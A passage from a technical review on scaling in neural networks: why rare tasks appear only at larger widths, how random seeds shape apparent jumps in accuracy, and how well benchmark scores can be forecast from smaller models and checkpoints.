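A model can fail to learn a task because other tasks are more common or simpler. Suppose a task makes up 10% of the data and has a total strength of 1. If all the strength is in one feature, that feature has a utility of 0.1. If the strength is spread evenly over ten features, each has a utility of only 0.01, and the model would first learn a one-feature task of the same total strength that makes up 2% of the data.

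Trained networks followed the ranking closely on mixtures of 32 tasks. When Huang and colleagues extended training from 100,000 steps to 1 million, the tasks that had ranked too low were still unlearned. In the simplest version, where every task has one feature, the k-th most common task should appear at width k. It did, apart from small irregularities caused by the choice of test widths. For example, their grid skipped width 5, so the fifth task first appeared at width 6, making its threshold look higher than it was.

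### A worked threshold

Suppose a network has filled its w neurons with the w most useful common features. Turning one neuron slightly towards a rare feature lowers the loss only if the rare feature is more useful than the one it displaces. The easiest one to displace is the weakest, with utility μ_w. Counting only common features in μ, the critical width for a rare feature with frequency π_r and strength λ_r is

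$$w_{\text{crit}} = \min\{\,w : \mu_w \le \pi_r\lambda_r\,\}$$

If the utilities of common features fall as 1/n², the first has a utility of 1, the second 0.25 and the tenth 0.01. A rare feature with a utility of 0.0001 has the same utility as the hundredth common feature, so the critical width is 100. Below that width, the network lowers its loss more by keeping common features than by keeping the rare one. If the rare task becomes half as frequent, the rare feature's utility falls to 0.00005 and the critical width rises to 142, the first whole number above √20,000.

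At the threshold width of 100, performance on the rare task changes completely, but the average loss hardly changes. The features beyond the hundredth have a total utility of about 0.01, so gaining one worth 0.0001 removes only about 1% of the remaining loss.

### Learning and then overwriting

The ranking describes where training ends up. Along the way, a small network does start to learn a rare task each time it sees an example, and then loses what it learned. Huang and colleagues show this with a single neuron shared by a common and a rare task. Let θ be the angle between the neuron's direction and the direction that suits the common task. A rare example increases θ, and every common example reduces it again. If θ is small, what remains after G common steps in a row is

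$$\theta_G \approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\theta_0$$

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, 82% of the rare task's progress remains after 10 common steps, 14% after 100, and less than 0.01% after 500. If rare examples come 500 steps apart, the neuron starts almost from nothing each time. With two neurons, each can settle on one task, and the conflict disappears.

Extra width also weakens the updates that do the overwriting. A common task changes the network only to the extent that the network still gets it wrong. If δ is the total utility of the common features that the network has not captured, the combined gradient G_F from the common tasks satisfies

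$$\|G_F\| \le 2\sqrt{\mu_1\,\delta}$$

In the worked example, δ is about 0.01 for the best network of width 100 and 0.0025 for the best of width 400, so the upper limit on the gradient is half as large at width 400.

To test whether gaps between examples matter, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for a number of steps, then put all the missed examples into one batch, so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned the task briefly after each such batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept part of each gain and built on it. Longer gaps hurt learning at every width, but far more in narrow networks. Since utility was the same whatever the gap, the timing of the examples must matter too.

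### Rare tasks in language-model training

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effects in language models. They trained five models with the OLMo design, an openly published one, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text:

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Hidden width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7.0 million | 8 | 64 |
| 20M | 28.8 million | 16 | 192 |
| 300M | 371 million | 16 | 1,024 |
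| 1B | 1.28 billion | 16 | 2,048 |
| 4B | 4.71 billion | 16 | 4,096 |

They inserted examples of two invented tasks into this text. They chose 100 unrelated tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model sees two of these tokens and must predict which of two label tokens follows, depending on whether the first token's number is smaller. In the modular addition task, it must predict the token whose number is the sum of the two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and they kept half of them for testing. The model can't have memorised the answers to the test pairs, so it must work out the hidden order or arithmetic to score well.

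The frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or roughly from 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the rare versions of both tasks much better than small models did. On modular addition, only the larger models went from memorising the training pairs to answering new ones, and only at the higher frequencies.

The clearest results come from varying how often examples of the comparison task appeared in training. When examples were fairly common, at frequencies of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, every model's task loss followed nearly the same curve when plotted against its loss on ordinary text, though larger models moved along the curve faster. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one example per batch, the smaller models left the curve one by one, and their task loss levelled off at different values. Larger models also did better at this frequency when all models used the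 same amount of compute.

Performance on the same task, in models of the same sizes, depended strongly on size only when the task was rare. The small models made progress on it when they saw it more often, so a lack of room for the task itself can't explain this dependence.

The lowest frequency is weaker evidence because, with one example every ten batches, a run of about 50,000 batches contains around 5,000 examples, enough to show each training pair once. A small model might have done better with a longer run.

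The timing of examples also mattered. Inserting 100 examples every 100 batches left a higher task loss than inserting one in every batch, although the total was the same. To look for interference directly, Huang and colleagues selected neurons that were important for the comparison task and measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the task. Cosine similarity is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. It averaged 0.10 (spread 0.09) for the 20M model and almost exactly zero (spread 0.02) for the 1B model.

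In the small model, then, ordinary text kept disturbing the neurons that the task depended on. But the average is positive, so on balance the disturbance pointed slightly towards the task. That looks more like noise drowning out a weak signal than the steady overwriting in the one-neuron example.

The experiment can't show how sharp the threshold is, because it has no models in the 13-fold gap between 20M and 300M. The 4M model also has half as many layers as the others, so its failures could be partly due to its lack of depth. Huang and colleagues present their account as one of several explanations for why larger models do better, alongside limits on what a network can represent and differences in how efficiently it learns from data.

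### When skills differ in cost

The calculations so far assume that every skill takes up the same amount of capacity. *The generalization phase diagram*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, informally drops this assumption. It treats a program or network as a collection of learned circuits, each with an importance (how many cases it handles) and a complexity (how much capacity it takes up). A system with limited capacity keeps the circuits with the most importance per unit of complexity. For example, a French-language program that is short of memory should keep the rule for regular verbs and drop the list of irregular ones.

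A common skill can require a larger model than a rarer one if it takes up many more neurons. For example, a skill that helps on 1% of predictions and takes up 1,000 neurons helps less per neuron than one that helps on 0.1% and takes up ten, so the first would need a larger model.

A skill might also appear gradually. In the essay's example, a program must recognise strings that begin with certain prefixes. With an alphabet of 100 letters, there is one special prefix of one letter, 100 of two letters and 10,000 of three letters. Each group covers 1% of all strings. A program could learn half of the three-letter group and gain half a percentage point, so accuracy rises bit by bit rather than all at once. The rise still looks fairly steep on a logarithmic axis, because going from 10% to 90% of that group takes only about eight times as much memory.

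The picture is deliberately crude, and according to the essay, real networks don't divide neatly into separate circuits. A model may also learn a simple circuit early and a better but more complicated one late, so the order of learning may not match the ranking.

Another open question is why the usefulness of skills should follow a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives one from a model in which data are points on a grid. Random links join neighbouring points that the same function can handle. At a critical density of links, the sizes of the connected clusters follow a power law, and each cluster acts as a separate subtask. A model gains most by fitting the largest cluster first. As the returns diminish, it gains more by also giving some capacity to the next cluster, so several subtasks can improve gradually at once.

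For data with many dimensions, this theory gives an α of 1, far above the 0.083 measured on Pythia. The two numbers may not conflict, because Brill does not settle how the theory's measure of capacity translates into parameters. But the theory does not yet explain the exponent for language.

All of these models also treat skills as independent. In language, one skill often builds on another, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy might be more realistic. A rare skill that many others depend on could be more valuable than other equally rare skills.

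### Why the threshold moves with the training data

A threshold that comes from competition depends on what else is in the training data. In the worked example, doubling the rare task's frequency lowers the critical width from 100 to 71, and quadrupling it lowers the width to 50. In general, if common utilities fall as n^(−s), the critical width is proportional to the rare task's frequency raised to the power −1/s. The example uses s = 2, a steep fall that makes the threshold fairly insensitive to frequency. The Pythia results imply an exponent of 1.083 for language, and at that value halving a skill's frequency would make the required model about 1.9 times larger.

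New data can also raise the critical width. Suppose a team replaces half of its text with computer code, which has its own common features with the same pattern of utilities. This halves every old utility, including the rare task's, and adds a second set of common features that compete for the same neurons. The critical width rises from 100 to 199, even though the rare task is as frequent within the old text as before.

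This could be one reason model families with similar designs jump in accuracy at different sizes. A critical size measured on one family's training data may not apply to another family.

A limit on what the network can represent doesn't move like this, because more training doesn't add layers. If a small model fails at a task after ordinary training, researchers can therefore test whether size is the limit by training a model of the same size with the task made much more frequent, or on the task alone. Success would show that the small model had room and that competition, or too few examples, kept it from learning. Training on the same number of task examples, packed more closely together, would help separate those two explanations. Failure would be less informative, because training can miss a solution that the network could represent.

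Sanford and colleagues trained their small transformers on every number of lookups up to 16 at the same time, so the harder tasks may have competed with the easier ones for capacity. Training the four-layer model on 16 lookups alone would help show how much of its failure was due to depth.

Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a task may be a cheaper way to teach it than training a larger model. In the worked example, a network of width 50 can learn the rare feature if the task becomes four times as frequent. When a task makes up a tiny share of the data, quadrupling its frequency takes very little extra text.

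## How much of a jump depends on the random seed?

When a task depends on a single skill, the random seed can affect whether a model of a given size succeeds, and therefore the size at which accuracy jumps. On broad benchmarks, changing the seed usually moves accuracy by a few points at most, far less than the well-known jumps. The multi-seed studies of larger models provide little evidence about the sizes where benchmark accuracy jumps, so the seed's effect at those sizes is still mostly unknown.

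Most scaling plots can't show how much a jump depends on the random seed because they have only one training run per size, usually because more would be too expensive. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed training, used one seed per configuration and put the compute into tuning instead. Each point on a single-seed plot is one draw from the distribution of scores that different seeds would produce. That matters little if the distribution is narrow, but a lot if the runs fall into two groups with very different scores.

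### Hundreds of runs of the same small model

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, with 200 seeds per size for addition and 250 for counting. Both tasks tested whether a model could handle longer inputs than it had seen in training. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. They wrote their answers backwards, with hints that marked which digits belonged together. The counting models learned to write out sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60.

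At many sizes, the exact-match scores formed two clusters, one of failing runs and one of succeeding runs, with few in between. As the addition models grew, the most common score jumped from the failing cluster to the succeeding one. The average score changed more gradually, as did the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs.

The most common score can jump like this even if the share of runs that succeed changes little. If 45% of runs succeed at one size and 55% at the next, the most common score goes from near zero to near 100%. A team that trains one model at each size is likely to see something close to the most common score.

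To show how much curves can differ, Zhao and colleagues picked two extremes from 250 seeds on the counting task, the one with the most abrupt improvement and the one with the steadiest. The first curve has a sudden jump and the second is close to a straight line, although the training data and settings were the same. The same seed produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is in effect a series of independent draws.

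The chance of success rose abruptly at some steps in model size. With eight attention heads per layer, all addition models with one or two layers failed, and a cluster of successful runs first appeared at three layers. With six layers, a successful cluster first appeared at two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task, though models had to be larger still before most runs succeeded. On the counting task, one-layer models failed the longer test at every width, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on, which fits the idea that some tasks need a minimum depth.

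A minimum capacity measured this way depends on the number of seeds and the length of training. If all 200 runs fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. With only a few seeds, the estimated minimum can be far too high. If 10% of runs succeed at some size, a team that trains three models has a 73% chance of seeing all three fail, and may conclude that the size is too small.

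Larger models don't always succeed more often. When Zhao and colleagues widened the four-layer counting models, average accuracy fell and then rose again. The successful runs kept improving, so the dip occurred because a smaller share of runs succeeded. A reader who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that the successful runs had become less accurate.

In a third experiment, small language models learned to turn statements into questions. The training questions fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one, and the test distinguished between them. With three layers, the 80 runs clustered around 70% accuracy, meaning they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. Each larger model was more consistent, but its score depended more on the seed. The average over seeds can also jump. When the researchers varied the training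 sentences instead of the model size, average accuracy rose from near zero to about 80% once 10% of those sentences favoured the correct rule.

Exact match alone could split the runs into two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token of the answer. This measure has no cutoff, and the addition runs still formed two clusters. The counting runs that failed were more spread out. The highest loss is still a demanding measure, because a single bad token determines it, but a smooth spread of skill would not normally produce two separate clusters.

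### One run per size: a worked example

Suppose a team trains five models of increasing size, and the probability that a run learns the task is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A run that learns it scores near 100%, and a run that doesn't scores near zero. The underlying trend is then as gradual as it could be. With one run per size, the team sees one of these patterns:

| Pattern | Probability |
|---|---|
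| Jump between sizes 1 and 2 | 8.5% |
| Jump between sizes 2 and 3 | 19.8% |
| Jump between sizes 3 and 4 | 19.8% |
| Jump between sizes 4 and 5 | 8.5% |
| A larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded | 41.4% |
| All five succeed or all five fail | 1.9% |

A jump between sizes 2 and 3, for example, requires the first two runs to fail and the other three to succeed. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 19.8%.

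The team sees a single clean jump 57% of the time, and its plot doesn't show that the jump could have come elsewhere. If two teams repeat the experiment and both find a clean jump, they will put it in different places 71% of the time. They might look for a difference in their data or architecture that doesn't exist. In the 41% of cases where the curve goes down somewhere, the team might report that scaling hurts the task over some range. A finer size grid would not solve this problem, because each added size would still be a single draw.

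Training with several seeds at each size would test whether success depends on a fixed size threshold. The next table shows how likely each of the three middle sizes is to produce both successes and failures, which would rule out such a threshold. It also shows how often the third size has a higher success rate than the second, as it should.

| Seeds per size | Sizes 2, 3 and 4 all show both outcomes | Size 3 beats size 2 |
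|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 35% |
| 5 | 65% | 64% |
| 10 | 94% | 76% |
| 25 | over 99% | 91% |
| 50 | over 99% | 98% |

Ten seeds are therefore enough to show that outcomes are mixed, but not to trace the trend reliably. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, use a standard formula for the 95% margin on an accuracy score, which also works for a success rate S measured over n seeds:

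$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is 31 points with ten seeds, 14 with 50 and 7 with 200. The team would need about 45 seeds at each size to have a 50% chance of finding the 20-point difference between the second and third sizes statistically significant by the conventional threshold.

If each model is twice the size of the one before and all train on the same amount of text, training ten seeds at all five sizes takes about 19 times as much compute as one run of the largest model. Training three or four seeds at every size, then adding more at the sizes where their accuracies differ widely, would take less compute.

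### Why larger models might succeed more often

One possible reason is that a larger network makes more attempts at once. Suppose each of w attention heads has an independent chance q of finding the pattern that a task needs, and one success is enough. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = 1-(1-q)^w$$

With q = 0.1, the success rate is 10% with one head, 34% with four and 81% with 16. Raising the rate from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many heads, even though each run either succeeds completely or fails.

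Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, found a similar pattern on parity puzzles with n bits, of which k determine the answer. They trained 50 networks for each combination of width and number of training examples. The share that succeeded generally increased with both, and extra width could make up for missing data. They also proved that, for the hardest puzzle of this kind, the probability of learning anything is at most

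$$\frac{2\,r\,T}{\tau^2\binom{n}{k}}$$

where r is the number of parameters, T the number of training steps and τ the size of the error in the gradient. The binomial coefficient counts the possible sets of k bits. When the limit is well below 1, doubling the network can at most double it, so the limit rises gradually with size. It is only an upper limit, and the actual success rate could be much lower.

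The search explanation doesn't hold everywhere, even for parity. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports 1,000 runs per setting, on networks of up to 3 million neurons, and finds no sign that extra neurons speed up learning in the way that parallel guessing would. Wider networks mainly had fewer very slow runs, which could still raise the share of runs that finish within a fixed training budget. Edelman and colleagues, unlike that study, limited the number of training examples. Independent attempts also can't explain why wider counting models succeeded less often over part of the range.

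The random seed affects both whether and when a language model learns a skill. Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia models with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The models that learned it did so at widely different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. If half the runs at a given size fail, then, those runs may have needed more training.

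They also tested what changed at that point by taking the model saved just before a skill appeared and giving up to 16 of its attention heads the attention patterns from the next saved copy. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the skill appeared late in some runs because those patterns formed late. However, each test used a single prompt, and different prompts for the same task started to work at different times.

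The seed sometimes has little effect on timing. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that, for each of the six combinations of batch size and text length tested, models trained with three different seeds formed induction heads at nearly the same point. Induction heads find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it. This is useful in almost any text, so perhaps every run learns to do it as soon as it can.

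### Relearning MMLU from a partly reset model

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already trained. They gave new random weights to the last attention layer and to the output layer, which turns internal vectors into token probabilities. Then they trained the whole model again on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. They used 80 seeds for each mixture at 0.5 billion parameters.

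With 5% MMLU data, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near 0%. With 10%, they split into two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or more. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with only 10% MMLU data. At smaller proportions, its scores also formed two clusters across 20 seeds.

The clusters also appeared in the log-likelihood of the answers. For the smaller model with 10% MMLU data, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak (p < 0.001). Loss on the general training data formed one smooth peak across the same 80 seeds, so the split was specific to the task.

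This is decent evidence that seeds can split a language model's results into two groups, but weaker evidence about the usual MMLU jump. The failing models scored below the 25% chance floor because they didn't produce a valid option, so the gap between the groups mainly reflects answer format. The usual scoring compares only the four option letters and would probably have put the failing models near 25%. The comparison between sizes is also confounded by training length, because the larger model trained for five passes over the data and the smaller one for two.

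Partial resetting also leaves most of the network unchanged. All 80 runs start with the same trained lower layers, so they can't show how much full training runs would differ. Their spread could be too small because they share those layers, or too large because further training on limited data is itself unstable. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found large differences between seeds when training continued from a single pretrained model, especially on small datasets. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the standard deviation across five seeds was about 3.6 points on COPA, a small test of cause and effect, and only about 0.3 on QQP, a much larger set of question pairs.

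Another shortcut, repeating only the end of training, can make the seed seem to matter less than it does. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of training for a 1.6-billion-parameter model, using three separate sets of text. MMLU accuracy was 36.1%, 36.2% and 36.3%. But if the seed determines early in training whether a model learns a skill, runs that share the first 90% will all have learned it or all have missed it.

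### Larger models trained from scratch

Full training runs with different seeds mostly reach similar losses and average benchmark scores. For models with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of about 0.008 across seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds at 3 billion parameters had average benchmark scores of 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports larger swings, of 2 to 4 points, on individual benchmarks for models with 1.3 billion parameters.

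Madaan and colleagues ran the largest such test of these. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, changing only the random initial weights:

| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 0.1 points |
| MMLU | 25.9% | 0.5 points |
| HumanEval | 11.9% | 1.8 points |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 0.5 points |

These numbers rule out widely separated clusters of similar size. If a share p of runs succeeds and the clusters are d points apart, the standard deviation is at least

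$$d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

On HumanEval, the seed had a small effect at this stage. Accuracy had already begun to rise, averaging 12%, but the standard deviation across runs was less than 2 points. If half the runs had scored 0% and half 24%, the average would have been the same, but the standard deviation would have been 12 points.

MMLU is less informative because all ten models were still near chance. Madaan and colleagues also trained one model with 13 billion parameters for longer, and its MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion tokens, in both accuracy and a graded score. A single run cannot show whether other seeds would have jumped at the same point. The ten smaller models scored 37.5% when they chose between the full texts of the answers instead of the letters, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. They all had some of the knowledge but probably lacked the ability to use the letter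 format, the same ability that separated the two Qwen clusters.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained Pythia models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest size in which the loss had spiked during training. Four of the harder tests stayed at chance in all the models, so they couldn't reveal anything about a jump.

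This seems to conflict with the results of Baherwani and colleagues, who found that, at the same five sizes, some seeds produced models that learned to continue a repeated sequence and others didn't. Averaging over many skills can explain the difference. Suppose a benchmark draws equally on M independent skills, and each run has a 50% chance of learning each one. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs is 50 points if M is 1, 5 points if M is 100, and 1.6 points if M is 1,000. When M is large, the models could differ a lot in what they have learned and still get similar scores.

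The random seed also affects which answers a model chooses. On two science tests, van der Wal and colleagues measured how often models with different seeds chose the same option. Agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally popular options, a score of 0.5 means the models gave the same answer on about 63% of questions.

The seed should therefore matter most on narrow tests, such as sums with a fixed number of digits, and on broad tests whose questions all depend on one skill, such as answering with a letter. Counting and addition may be more sensitive to the seed than other narrow tasks, because Zhao and colleagues tested them on inputs longer than those used in training. Allen-Zhu avoided such tests because their results are often unstable across seeds.

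Ordinary seed noise can be estimated from a single run, which takes less compute than training with many seeds. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, 10 with different initial weights and 10 with different data orders. Across benchmarks, the spread between runs correlated closely with how much the score fluctuated over the last saved copies of a single run (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). But this method can't detect whether runs with different seeds fall into two clusters. A run that failed to learn a skill may score near zero in all of its last copies, with almost no fluctuation, even if half of the other seeds would have succeeded.

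## Can the rise be forecast from smaller models or earlier checkpoints?

Forecasts of benchmark accuracy are often right to within a few points when some of the smaller models already score above chance. They are much worse when every model in the fit scores at chance, because flat scores are consistent with a rise at almost any larger size. Researchers have still forecast a few rises that were entirely outside the data they fitted, by giving small models hints or by fitting easy and hard questions separately. But they chose parts of both methods after seeing the whole curve.

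### Two curves with the same beginning

Forecasters often fit a logistic curve to accuracy:

$$A(x) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-k(x-m)}}$$

Here x is the logarithm of model size, M the ceiling, m the midpoint and k the slope. Well below the midpoint, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the curve is nearly a plain exponential:

$$A(x) \approx M e^{-km}\, e^{kx}$$

Scores in this range determine k and the product M e^(−km), but not M and m separately. If the ceiling M doubles and the midpoint m moves right by (ln 2)/k, the product stays the same. The table shows two such curves with k = 3 per tenfold increase in size, so their midpoints differ by a factor of 1.7 in size.

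| Model size (parameters) | Ceiling 50%, midpoint 10 billion | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 17 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 300 million | 0.51% | 0.52% |
| 1 billion | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 3 billion | 8.6% | 9.4% |
| 10 billion | 25% | 33% |
| 100 billion | 48% | 91% |

On a test of 1,000 questions, the random error on a score of 9% is about 0.9 points. A team with models of up to 3 billion parameters therefore couldn't tell these curves apart, and its forecast for 100 billion parameters could be anywhere from 48% to 91%. The problem is worse on a four-option test, where random guessing gets 25% right. The 1-billion-parameter model would score only 1.8 points above chance, with a random error of about 1.4 points.

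Fixing the ceiling in advance removes the ambiguity, but the forecast then depends on guessing the ceiling correctly. If ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys keep accuracy below 100%, a curve with a 100% ceiling will be too high.

### Breaks that leave no trace

A logistic curve has only one shape. Caballero and colleagues proposed a more flexible family in 2022, called broken neural scaling laws, which join several power laws with smooth bends. Krajewski and colleagues, whose direct fits to accuracy appeared earlier, also tried the version with one bend:

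$$Q - a = \frac{b}{C^{p}\left[1 + (C/T)^{1/s}\right]^{qs}}$$

Q is accuracy, C is training compute and T is the compute at the break. Well below T, the bracket is close to 1, so Q − a follows a power law with exponent −p. Well above T, the exponent is −(p + q). Smaller values of the constant s make the change in exponent sharper.

A gradual break affects scores long before compute reaches T. With q = 1 and s = 1, the bracket changes Q − a by 9% at a tenth of T. With a sharper break, s = 0.1, the change is about one part in 100 billion at a tenth of T and only 0.01% at half of T, too small for any practical test to detect. The formula can describe a sharp jump once somebody has measured scores on both sides, but nobody can use scores from below the break to predict where the jump will occur or how large it will be.

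The broken law's extra flexibility didn't improve forecasts on average. When Krajewski and colleagues predicted held-out runs on twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.5 percentage points with the broken law and 2.0 with their simpler formula. Each did better on six benchmarks. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the error was 8.1 points with the broken law and 5.6 with the simpler formula.

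### From size to loss, and from loss to accuracy

Another approach first predicts the loss on the task, then predicts accuracy from that loss. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small models with 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size on four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter, for a total of 16 runs. Their targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. All the small runs together took less than 1% of the compute of the two targets. The smaller target used roughly 80 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs, and the larger target roughly 200 times as much.

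The first step predicts the task loss L from model size and training tokens. It uses the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to overall loss, with one term for size, one for data and a constant. Here, L is the negative log probability of the right answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. The second step turns the loss into accuracy with a sigmoid:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

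Since accuracy rises as loss falls, k is negative. To fit this curve, Bhagia and colleagues used about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy, most of them from models saved partway through training. They also added one artificial point, with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%. This point kept the fit stable on tasks where the small models did badly, but it also pulled the curve's ceiling towards 100%. The fitted ceiling therefore reflects an assumption where the early data didn't determine it.

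The next table gives their errors for the 7-billion-parameter model as a percentage of the true value. To measure the error from the second step alone, they used the model's real loss instead of the predicted one.

| Task | Loss (step 1) | Accuracy from real loss (step 2) | Accuracy, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
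| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

On MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, the forecasts were within two percentage points for both targets. The average error over all eight tasks was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger.

Some of this accuracy is luck. On PIQA and Social IQa, the full forecast was better than the second step alone, so the errors of the two steps must have partly cancelled. On ARC-Challenge, the errors added up. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted loss was 11.7% off, but accuracy changed by only a few percent, so the sigmoid must be fairly flat there. The same loss error on a steep part of the curve would have changed accuracy much more.

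Noise in the small models helped show which tasks would be forecast badly. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much a 1.3-billion-parameter model's loss on each task fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Tasks with larger fluctuations tended to have larger errors in the second step. The correlation was 0.82 over ten tasks, including two noisy ones that they left out of the main set.

The good MMLU forecast was for a version of the test in which models choose between the full texts of the answers, where even small models improve steadily. The well-known jump occurs in the usual version, where models answer with a letter. Bhagia and colleagues say that models can't do this until they have several billion parameters. They found that version harder to extrapolate and left it mostly to future work. The method therefore succeeded on curves that had already begun to rise among the small models.

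### When loss is a poor guide

Accuracy doesn't always follow loss this neatly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, plotting each task's scores against validation loss, the loss on text held out from training. On 18 tasks (39%), the scores came close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, scattered widely, showed no trend, or followed an S-curve.

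This 39% may understate the share of tasks that a forecaster could predict, because it counts S-curves as failures even though the sigmoid in the two-step method is meant to fit them. It could also overstate that share, because a good fit to existing scores doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

More worryingly, the same task can behave differently in different studies. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that two research groups both used. On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores rose and fell as scale increased, while the other's followed a clean trend. The groups used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend appeared in the other study, which covered a wider range.

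The relation between loss and benchmark accuracy can also depend on the text used to measure the loss. Models trained on two different web collections, C4 and RedPajama, had the same HellaSwag accuracy at any given loss on web text. When the loss was measured on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 had much higher accuracy at the same loss. A curve fitted to one family of models may therefore mispredict another family's accuracy, even if both use the same validation text and benchmark.

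### What checkpoints add

Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, give a forecaster many more data points than there are model sizes, without extra training. Bhagia and colleagues got 1,400 points from 16 training runs this way. With loss on the horizontal axis, a half-trained model with 760 million parameters can fall between the finished models with 370 million and 760 million.

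This assumes that two models with the same loss have the same abilities, regardless of how they reached that loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, make the same assumption and cite evidence that it holds across sizes, architectures and training settings, as long as the training data stay the same. Du and colleagues' results on MMLU and GSM8K also support it. But it can't hold for every task. When Huang and colleagues made an invented task rare in the training text, small models did worse on it than larger models with the same loss on ordinary text. The assumption would also fail for a task that needs a minimum depth, because a shallow model can't gain layers by training longer.

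Checkpoints fill in the curve between model sizes but don't extend it much. The largest model usually has the lowest loss in the data at the end of its run, so checkpoints can't show a rise that starts at a lower loss. Checkpoints from one run also share a seed, so a hundred of them carry much less information than a hundred separate runs.

Another problem is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss further, so a checkpoint from the middle isn't equivalent to a finished model trained on the same amount of text. In experiments by Lourie, Cho and colleagues, reducing the learning rate at the end of every run cut the squared error of their loss forecasts by 98%.

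They also found that badly tuned small models can hide the trend in loss. They fitted a loss law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. No law was visible when they tried only 4 or 16 training settings at each size. One appeared with 64 settings, but it became accurate only with 256. Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tried four random settings would have a 28% chance of getting that close at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. Its small models would look worse than they should, and scaling would seem to help more than it does.

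### The order in which tasks appear

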